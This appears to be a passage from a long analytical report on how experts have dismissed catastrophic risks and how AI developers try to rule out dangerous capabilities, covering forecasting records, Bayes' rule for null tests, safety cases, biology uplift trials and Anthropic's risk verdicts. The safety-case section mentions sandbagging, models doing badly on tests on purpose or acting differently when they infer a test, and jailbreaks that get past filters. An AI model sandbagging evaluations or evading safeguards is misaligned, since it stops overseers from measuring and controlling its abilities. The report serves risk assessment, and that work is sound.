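An optimist can point out that PHP was a severe test. The flaws had been in software used by most of the web for more than a decade, and friendly researchers using AI helped get them repaired before criminals could exploit them widely. Cybersecurity may now be in the middle of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where better tools expose old mistakes faster than people can correct them. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes a possible future in which AI routinely finds and repairs flaws as software is written. According to the post, completely flaw-free code is impossible, but developers could remove every flaw that is easy to find.

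A pessimist can accept all of this and still object that nobody knows how long the middle of the curve will last. The lag behind closed models has shortened, attackers can turn patches into attacks cheaply, and some were exploiting the PHP flaws before a patch was public. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* says that AI will help both attackers and defenders, but that nobody knows how much each will gain.

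On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction. Many people patched in a hurry because of the warnings, so the lack of a disaster afterwards is only weak evidence that ignoring the warnings would have been safe.

The optimist has the better case for software that a well-funded team maintains and that updates automatically, but the pessimist does for neglected servers and old devices. Nobody will patch those, so finding vulnerabilities faster helps only the attacker. An attacker with a choice will usually pick the neglected machine, so a rule-out based on stronger defence has to cover the worst-maintained systems that could be part of the pathway.

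## Comparing the three records, false alarms included

Some dismissals of danger failed within days, while others have lasted for decades. The nuclear, biological and computer-security cases compare as follows.

| Dismissal | Argument | Years until tested | Outcome | Assumption that gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic power is "moonshine" (Rutherford, 1933) | Physical limit | 12 | Failed | Proton beams were the only method |
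| No Soviet bomb for 20 years (Groves, after the war) | Physical limit | About 4 | Failed | Soviet industry could not do the work |
| No Soviet bomb before mid-1950 (CIA, 1948) | Physical limit | 1 | Failed | Old surveys had found all the ore |
| A bomb cannot ignite the air (Manhattan Project, 1942) | Physical limit | 3 | Held | None |
| Small groups cannot get fissile material | Physical limit | 80 so far | Holding | None so far |
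| Nobody can design a bomb without the secret (common post-war view) | Missing skill | About 20 | Failed on paper | Published physics was not enough |
| Smallpox is far harder to make than polio (experts, 2002) | Missing skill | 14 | Overtaken | The difficulty would last |
| Small groups lack the skill for biological weapons (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) | Missing skill | 12 so far | Holding | None so far |
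| Language models add no significant biological risk (US commission, 2024) | Missing skill | 1 | Overtaken | Models would stay much the same |
| No AI tool can design a virus (National Academies, 2025) | Missing skill | 0.5 | Failed as worded | No suitable training data existed |
| A flaw is "completely theoretical" (Microsoft, 1990s) | No known attack | Unknown | Failed | Nobody would write an attack |
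| Disconnected networks are safe (plant operators, until 2010) | Stronger defence | Unknown | Failed against a state | Attacks come over the internet |
| A PHP flaw can wait (PHP team, before August 2026) | No known attack | Under 2 | Failed | Nobody else would find a way |
| No real target breached through PHP (October 2026) | No known attack | 2 days | Failed | Unreported meant absent |

Nine of the fourteen claims failed at least in part, two were reasonable at the time but became outdated, and three have held. Of those three, only the claim about igniting the air rests on a law of nature. The other two depend on guards and on skills that can spread.

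Anyone who studied only these cases would probably decide that experts are complacent. Someone who studied only warnings could easily decide the opposite.

### Warnings that did not come true

At *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. By 1975 there were at most seven: the original four, China, Israel (which has never admitted to having the bomb) and India, which had tested a device the year before.

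Many specialists made the same mistake. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveyed six decades of forecasts about nuclear weapons and found them far more pessimistic overall than events justified. Independent experts did worse than intelligence agencies, but the agencies also made some very large errors. In 1957, for example, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it actually had four.

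The National Interest's *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?* describes a 2004–05 survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office that predicted as many as seven new nuclear states by 2016. According to the article, there were none. That is right only if North Korea, which announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons and first tested one in 2006, already counted as a nuclear state.

The 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, the collective view of the American intelligence agencies, was wrong about the present. It judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War, and many were determined not to do so again, which contributed to the 2002 error.

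In 2004 the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published *Nuclear Terrorism*. According to Industry Tap, an engineering news site, he considered a nuclear attack by terrorists on American soil within a decade "more likely than not". In December 2008 a commission created by Congress, with Allison among its members, warned that unless governments acted urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013.

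No nuclear attack happened. The commission's forecast is harder to score, because in April 2013 an American mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and others. Nobody died, and few people would say the commission had this kind of attack in mind, but the commission set no minimum number of deaths in its forecast.

A quiet decade is also weaker evidence against Allison's odds than critics usually assume. If the chance of an attack was 51%, the chance of a quiet decade was 49%. A rival who put the risk at 1% would have given a quiet decade a 99% chance, so the result favours the rival by a factor of only about two. A second quiet decade at the same odds would raise this to about four. Captions in Allison (2018), an article also called *Nuclear Terrorism*, give the chances of a successful attack in the decade that began in 2015 as both "better than even" and "better than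 ever". Only the first is a forecast that anyone can score, and that decade has also ended without an attack.

In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. The phrase had been in use since the 1990s. No cyberattack on the United States has come close to what he described, but Panetta set no date, so nobody can say he was wrong. The same is true of any undated warning, whereas an undated dismissal is proved wrong if the event ever happens. This alone would make failed dismissals easier to collect than failed warnings.

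Warnings about bioterrorism often described what an attack could do without showing that anyone was planning one. Milton Leitenberg, the biological-weapons specialist who later criticised Esvelt, objected when American officials treated a modelled attack on a city as part of the current threat. He called it a "classic vulnerability assessment" with no specific, validated threat behind it. Such an assessment can usefully identify a weakness, but it isn't evidence that anyone intends to exploit it.

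### The Rees and Pinker bet

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, offered a public bet that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The event had to fall within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. In 2017 the Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings going to charity.

Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, deliberately or by accident. In their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), Pinker's main reply was that any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely. He added that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the skill to engineer a superbug. This second argument is much stronger against terrorism than against laboratory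 accidents, which don't require anyone to want destruction.

Covid-19 then killed well over a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. But both men agreed they could not dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they postponed the decision. By June they thought the bet might never be settled.

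In 2022, Rees and Pinker found a way to settle their bet, using a rule from the forecasting site Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Matt Ridley, a science writer who believes that the virus came from a laboratory, reported the rule. The answer to Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) was no, so Pinker won.

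Ridley complained that the agencies would stay silent out of inertia or political caution, whatever the truth was. The rule did depend on what agencies said rather than on what had happened in Wuhan. In January 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, the CIA announced with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely. The announcement would not have counted even before the deadline, because the CIA is not a public health agency.

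Shortly before he won, Pinker told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%, so he thought it more likely than not that Rees had been right. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) explained that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, whereas a scientist should keep taking in new evidence, and he accepted that his win did not settle the scientific question. That question was still open in July 2026, when the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former US infectious-disease chief, revived the debate, according to *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026).

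This bet was much clearer than most public arguments about catastrophe because it specified a number of casualties and a deadline. But it did not specify how to establish the cause, so someone counting successful dismissals could reasonably mark Pinker's as correct, wrong or undecided.

### Why there is no simple failure rate

Nine failures in fourteen is a rate of 64%, but that rate is a very poor guide to the next dismissal because people remember the cases that went wrong. Rutherford's "moonshine" is famous because he was mistaken, and nobody quotes the physicists who correctly dismissed other energy sources. Even the person who made a correct dismissal may forget it. *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten* (Econlib, 2024) describes a bet about the risk of a nuclear attack, in which the writer had been rightly optimistic but the loser had to remind him of the bet.

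Yusuf's survey contains many of these forgotten successes. Every country that eventually built nuclear weapons had been on forecasters' lists of suspects, so the forecasters were right about all the countries they left off. Few of them would have thought of leaving a country off as a prediction.

A fair count has to start with forecasts recorded in advance. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues used such a set in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

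When specialists in nuclear weapons dismissed a change, giving it less than even odds, they were wrong in 18 of 792 forecasts, or 2%. When they warned of one, giving it better than even odds, they were wrong in 15 of 66, or 23%. The 18 mistaken dismissals were also 26% of the 69 forecasts about changes that did happen. A history of famous failures starts from events that happened, so it makes experts look worse than a count of all their dismissals would.

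Neither figure applies directly to catastrophes. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so the hundreds of forecasts cover very few actual changes. A forecaster who dismissed every candidate over every period would have been wrong only about 8% of the time. Giving an event less than even odds is also a far weaker claim than ruling it out. The forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and write zero for any estimate closer to zero than to 10%, so a 4% risk and a one-in-a-million risk received the same answer.

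The rate also varies by subject. Specialists who dismissed changes to national borders were wrong 9% of the time. In Tetlock's earlier, broader study of political and economic forecasts, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance did happen, according to a review of his *Superforecasting*.

Some warnings may have prevented what they warned about. Kennedy made his forecast while defending talks on a nuclear test ban, and he qualified it with "unless we are successful". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons relatively successful. A forecast of what will happen if nobody acts is coherent, though critics told Allison that he could not call nuclear terrorism both inevitable and preventable.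 Such a forecast is very hard to test once people have acted.

Comparing people who heeded a warning with people who ignored it can help show whether the warning was exaggerated. Pinker's example of a false alarm was Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Programmers had spent years repairing software, so their work could have prevented the failures. However, countries that had spent little on repairs, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few serious problems. This suggests that the warnings were exaggerated, though these countries also benefited from software that others had fixed. Nobody can make the same comparison for nuclear weapons, because we can't observe what would have happened if governments had ignored Kennedy.

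Other dangers have not yet had enough time to occur. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which biological-risk experts put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters (people with strong records on shorter-term questions) put it at 0.8%. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, the experts' forecast implies a 99.8% chance of no catastrophe in the first four years, and the superforecasters' forecast implies a slightly higher chance. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence about which group is right.

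Tetlock and colleagues found a similar problem with nuclear war. In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance of one within 25 years at 11%, while the other forecasters put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no war broke out, but they would have scored worse if one had. Both groups put the risk over 100 years at around 40%, a forecast that won't get its final score until 2097.

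### The pattern that survives

A dismissal from 2025 can appear among the failures by the end of 2026 only if it failed quickly, and any that will take 12 years to fail still look sound. So although Rutherford's dismissal lasted 12 years and the National Academies' claim about viruses lasted six months, these cases are not evidence that dismissals are failing faster. AI progress may be making dismissals fail sooner, but the cases can't show that. They also can't establish which of the three fields has the worst judgement, or whether experts are too complacent or too alarmed.

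Most of the failed dismissals treated an obstacle on one route as an obstacle on every route. The kind of mistake is more informative than the number of mistakes, because forgetting the correct dismissals makes failure look more common than it was but does not change what went wrong in the failed cases.

Hindsight is a more serious objection, because any false "never" looks too broad once someone has proved it false. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in 1975. He gave people a description of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group tended to think the ending it was given was the one to expect. Experts can also share this sort of bias. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argued that American specialists saw both the nuclear past and the nuclear future through one "proliferation paradigm".

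The pattern holds despite this objection because, in some cases, people had noticed the gap beforehand. The State Department's note of July 1949 said nobody could dismiss the possibility of a Soviet graphite reactor. PHP's developers had suspected a deeper problem before anyone showed them an attack. By contrast, the calculation on whether the air could ignite covered a specific reaction, and the physicists wrote down what it left out.

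People who gave failed warnings commonly made a different mistake. They treated the ability to cause harm as a sign that somebody would. Yusuf blames the early overestimates partly on attention to technology instead of intent, since many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to. Leitenberg made much the same complaint about bioterrorism. The evidence for this pattern is somewhat weaker, because the Iraq estimate does not fit it well. Analysts had good reason to suspect Saddam Hussein's intentions but were wrong about the weapons he had.

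## How much a failed test proves

A search that finds nothing is some evidence that there is nothing to find, and strong evidence if the search would very probably have found the thing had it been there. United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons for almost four months before the invasion and found no stockpiles. Supporters of the war often replied that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which is false as a general rule.

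Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts numbers on this. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI model has some dangerous ability. A test would catch the ability 70% of the time and never gives a false alarm. Now picture 1,000 models in the same position. About 200 have the ability, and the test catches 140 of them and misses 60. The 800 harmless models also come out clean, which makes 860 clean results. Of those, 60 belong to dangerous models, so after a clean result the chance of danger is 7%. A test that catches the ability 95% of the time would miss only 10 of the 200, and the chance would fall to 10 in 810, or about 1.2%. In general,

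P(danger | clean result) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Here p is the probability of danger before the test, and s is the test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects a danger that is present.

With a sensitivity of 10%, a clean result would lower the analyst's 20% only to 18%. Someone who began at 50% would still be at 23% after a clean result on the test with 70% sensitivity, so two people can accept the same result and reasonably disagree about what to do next.

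A second clean result from another test with 70% sensitivity would lower the analyst's estimate to about 2%, but only if the tests miss the ability independently. If both are short quizzes, and the ability appears only when someone works with the model for a week, the second result adds almost no evidence. Sensitivity is also hard to measure for the abilities that matter most, because measuring it directly would require a set of models already known to have them.

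### Counting clean trials

Sometimes the danger is a rate, such as how often a model gives harmful help when someone tries to trick it. If the true rate is r, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. When all n attempts do fail, testers can exclude with 95% confidence any rate that would make that result less than 5% likely. The cut-off is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

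Sixty clean trials put the attack's success rate below about 5%. At a 5% rate, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Getting the bound down to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. The trials also have to be independent and resemble what attackers would do, since 3,000 rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

Counting failure-free trials soon becomes impractical for catastrophes, because the acceptable probabilities are so low. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives, purely as an illustration, a limit of 1 in 10 million per year on the chance that an AI system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Supporting that limit from experience alone would take about 30 million years without such an event. A developer who wants to make a claim this strong has to argue from what the system cannot do.

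### The inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues set out the form of this argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). They compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument resembles the claim that the robber is an infant, and it would hold even if nobody locked the door. It has six premises:

1. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, has identified ways in which users or the system itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them.
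2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous work. A system that cannot do them cannot carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of how to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will remain unable to do the tasks throughout its period of use, even as it learns or people modify it.
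6. The red team is roughly as good as real attackers, and as the system itself, at finding ways to do harm.

Later in 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked the argument out for computer attacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start from the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it down until each part is specific enough to test. One part is that the system cannot help a technically minded amateur attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. The developer tests this with puzzles in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

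The template covers the easiest harmful uses first, on the reasoning that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. It also includes "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support the claims. These are the template's most useful feature because a reader can see where to attack the argument without reconstructing it.

### Where the premises fail

A model can fail a proxy task and still be dangerous, because the task may be harder than the real work or require a skill that an attacker could do without. Goemans and colleagues add that evaluators under commercial pressure have a reason to choose tasks on which the system does badly. The pass mark can also mislead. Setting it properly requires knowing how well people at each skill level do without AI, and few experiments have measured this.

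Weak elicitation is probably the easiest mistake to make. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. A model that fails a task after one careless prompt may pass with a better prompt, a web browser, or scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. Goemans and colleagues advise testers to keep improving all of these until the model stops failing for silly reasons and further effort brings little gain. Even then, a government may have better training examples than the testers do, such as private data on software flaws.

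Fine-tuning is a stronger check than prompting, but Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have a limited understanding of when it works. The training examples may be too few, or they may demonstrate one method when the model could have succeeded by another.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Models now often infer that they may be in a test, so testers can no longer assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use.

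The premise about later improvement is a forecast, and evidence from before release can support it only indirectly. Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that developers discover what a model can do after training it, whereas an aircraft maker works to a specification. Users then continue to discover new capabilities. For example, getting models to write out their reasoning step by step made them substantially more capable, with no change to the models.

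The usual remedy is a margin of safety. Testers give the model easier versions of the dangerous task, and if it fails those too, it can improve somewhat before the conclusion changes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a case that allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and scaffolding, plus some further training. Once actual progress reaches that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. This is sensible for a model on the developer's own computers, but a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, so the margin has to cover everything anyone might later do with it.

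Finally, attackers may be more inventive than the testers. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will miss some routes, so the developer must argue that it misses few that matter. Goemans and colleagues deal with entirely new kinds of attack by monitoring for them after release. They note that this could fail because the harm may come faster than anyone can respond, or because a developer has strong commercial reasons not to shut down a product. Monitoring is still worth doing, but a developer who relies on it is arguing that somebody would notice in time rather than that the system is unable to cause harm.

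Clymer and colleagues rated tests of dangerous abilities as potentially strong evidence but expected them to stop working as AI improved. They thought a system able to do half of the economy's mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. In computer security, the argument that a model lacks dangerous abilities already fails for at least one model, since OpenAI found in 2026 that Astra had the ability it was testing for.

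### Trials of whether AI helps people

In biology, the dangerous task usually needs a person to carry it out, so researchers run uplift trials, in which they randomly assign some people to work with an AI model and others to work without one. A difference between the groups is "statistically significant" if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, usually less than 5% of the time. A trial's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when the model has a real effect of a given size. Power therefore takes the place of sensitivity in Bayes' rule, and a null result from a trial with little power proves very little.

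Two trials from early 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes one with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. They answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students.

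Neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI had made many comparisons, which increases the risk that one will look impressive by luck, so it applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only that measure and skipped the correction. OpenAI also acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. With 25 people in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.7 standard deviations for even an uncorrected test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the correction raises that threshold. The students also had the ordinary version of GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals, which is a failure of elicitation.

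OpenAI rightly concluded from this that standard statistical tests are a poor fit when missing a danger would be worse than raising a false alarm. These tests guard mainly against false alarms, which makes sense for a scientist announcing a discovery, but here it means presuming there is no danger unless the evidence for one is strong.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) reports the other early trial, which Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran at RAND. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four scenarios, with up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model from summer 2023. Three extra teams with less relevant experience also had models. Eight specialists scored the plans for feasibility, and the scores did not differ significantly between teams with and without a model.

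Only four teams worked without AI, and Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did. Only an enormous AI effect would have stood out. They concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of the time could help with, though they warned that they had not measured how far beyond. The conclusion may have been true, but a comparison between so few teams can't establish it by itself.

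Anthropic's trial, reported in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, did find a large effect. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic calculated that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a factor of five or more would mean significant additional risk. The result was below both limits, but the groups were small and each average had a margin of about 13 points, so the true factor could easily have been above 2.8. Anthropic rightly treated the result as too close to rule the danger out.

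### Novices in the laboratory

Those three trials all tested what people could write down, but in the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested how well people could do hands-on biology work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the work did not know who had used AI.

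The main measure was how many people completed three linked tasks that stand in for the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The smaller measures favoured AI. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more people in the AI group than in the internet group completed the step in 21 cases. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few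 people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, but it makes "AI gave a little help" a better summary than "AI gave no help".

Elicitation was a problem here too. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to models never gave the models a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The models often gave wrong answers on a task of choosing pieces of DNA, and novices would have had trouble noticing. More practised users might have got considerably more help from the same models.

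Trials of written work have found much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This does not contradict Active Site's result, because success with AI shows uplift only when people without it do worse. More than half of Active Site's internet group also succeeded at growing cells, a task specialists had expected them to fail.

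### What "no significant difference" excludes

A null result excludes only effects outside its confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the main measure in Active Site's trial, that interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been or multiplied it by as much as 2.6. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the trial makes it unlikely that AI raised the rate above about 17%, but it does not rule out a doubling.

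The researchers had planned for roughly a doubling, assuming that 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Both pairs of figures imply a little more than a doubling, which is still inside the range. The trial did refute the expectation that so many novices would finish. This is reassuring about novices, with or without AI, but it left the researchers with only nine successes to compare.

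Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. For a tripling of the odds, the chance was 73%. By Bayes' rule, with the 36% figure, someone who initially saw a 20% chance that AI doubles the odds should still put it at about 14% after the trial found no significant effect. The actual results are slightly more reassuring because the AI group did a little worse on the main measure, though the results for individual steps point the other way. A trial with a good chance of detecting a doubling from such a low base would need more than 600 people, about four times as many as Active Site had.

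Numbers like that are hard to reach. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of an unreleased model in which more than 7,000 people were invited but only 527 usable teams remained at the end. The teams were divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with three groups for each. An even split would put about 44 teams in each group, more than OpenAI's 25 but still too few to detect a small effect reliably.

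Ruling out large effects is useful only if somebody has decided how large an effect would be dangerous. Anthropic used a factor of 2.8, but it applied to scores on written plans, so the laboratory figure of 2.62 does not rule out the danger by being lower. OpenAI admitted in 2024 that nobody knew how large an increase in access to information would matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers a rough way to convert uplift into risk. Its forecasters thought that if a future repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Some of that agreement may come from seeing the forecasts, so it is weak evidence that they are right.

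A null result also applies only to what the researchers tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends dropping the phrase "human uplift study" and instead naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. In those terms, Active Site estimated the effect of mid-2025 models on novices' completion of set laboratory tasks, compared with the internet alone. The participants' work was easier than an attacker's because somebody else had equipped and stocked the laboratory, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But the trial included no trained biologists, who can ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer.

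The models go out of date fastest. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, points out that companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running. A company typically has at most a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and this trial took a team of four more than a year. The organiser therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted, and tightening a model's safeguards if a trial turns out badly. As METR acknowledges, this works only for releases that a company can reverse. An open-weight release can't be reversed, so a trial that finds the danger six months later comes too late.

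## How AI developers have ruled dangers out, and how reviewers judged them

A developer usually has to decide on a release long before a trial like Active Site's could finish, so it relies on quicker tests and a good deal of judgement. Anthropic has explained its verdicts in more detail than most of its rivals, which makes them easier to check and, a little unfairly, easier to criticise.

### Two models, two verdicts

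In May 2025 Anthropic ruled out the need for stronger safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4, but not on the more capable Claude Opus 4. In the trial of written plans, which was inconclusive for Opus 4, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, or 1.7 times the score of people with only the internet, according to a later Anthropic summary. Even the top of the Sonnet 4 group's range, 53%, was only 2.1 times the internet group's average, well below Anthropic's limit of 2.8.

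Specialists from Deloitte also questioned both models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a biological weapon, although it made errors that would have stopped many attackers. They thought Sonnet 4 was about as helpful as an earlier model. But Sonnet 4 scored about 64% on one of the long virology tasks, within the 50% to 80% range where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation. The decision to rule the danger out for Sonnet 4 therefore depended on the trial and the specialists' judgement.

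Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explains how the company decided. One team tested several versions of each model, including some without safety training, and used the best score from any version, which is a sensible guard against weak elicitation. A second team criticised the first team's findings, and then the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision. Outside partners also tested the models, but the decision-makers all worked for Anthropic.

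Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards. It did not find strong evidence that the model could enable amateurs to build a weapon, but a precaution didn't require such evidence. Models already scored highly on most of the usual question sets, so those tests were no longer very informative. The tests also hardly covered the two obstacles that sceptics care about most, hands-on skill and access to a laboratory.

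Epoch AI also complained that outsiders could not interpret many of the results. Anthropic had said that a fivefold improvement would mean significant additional risk, but five times the internet group's score of 25% is 125%. Either scores could exceed 100% or no model could reach that threshold, and outsiders could not tell which because Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Publishing the maximum score would probably not help an attacker.

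Other developers had published less. Epoch AI counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and five for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google's. Epoch AI found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. More tests aren't necessarily better, but the differences make verdicts hard to compare. Epoch AI considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, so it may have posed the same danger that Anthropic couldn't rule out, but outsiders couldn't tell how it would have done in Anthropic's trial.

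### Known weapons: relying on filters

By February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report, it had largely stopped arguing that its models were unable to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It accepted that its stronger models might already be able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, and later in the year it treated several of them as having that ability. It did not repeat the planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, because it reserved such trials for weaker models whose status was still in doubt. This was reasonable, since another alarming result would not have changed the model's safeguards.

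Anthropic still rated the risk "very low but not negligible", but now based its argument on safeguards. Filters check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. To get past them, an attacker needs a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its restrictions. Anthropic assumed that a novice would need help over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked only briefly or on a few questions would not be enough.

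Anthropic had predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none since May 2025. But paid testers had found some privately, and Anthropic took longer to fix these than it had hoped.

Anthropic acknowledged that it would be less confident if short conversations turned out to be enough. The AI commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks they may be, because an attacker might be stuck on just one step that a single good answer could get them past. This objection is fair for people who already have some skill, but Anthropic's assumption that attackers would need longer conversations is more plausible for the novices it had in mind.

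### Novel weapons and a threshold that moved

Anthropic still relied on the argument that its model couldn't help create weapons more dangerous than any that exist. Its February verdict was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The automated tests gave little support even for that verdict. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on one set of questions about biological engineering, compared with 14% for people with doctorates. An earlier Claude model scored 73% on a set of data-analysis problems, compared with 62% for human experts.

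The reassurance came from tests with people. When experts used the model to plan a difficult virology task, their plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance that 1.8 or more would count towards ruling the danger out. Specialists who questioned the model found it useful for fast, broad research, but it invented citations and did not consistently produce original ideas. Anthropic admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most on this pathway.

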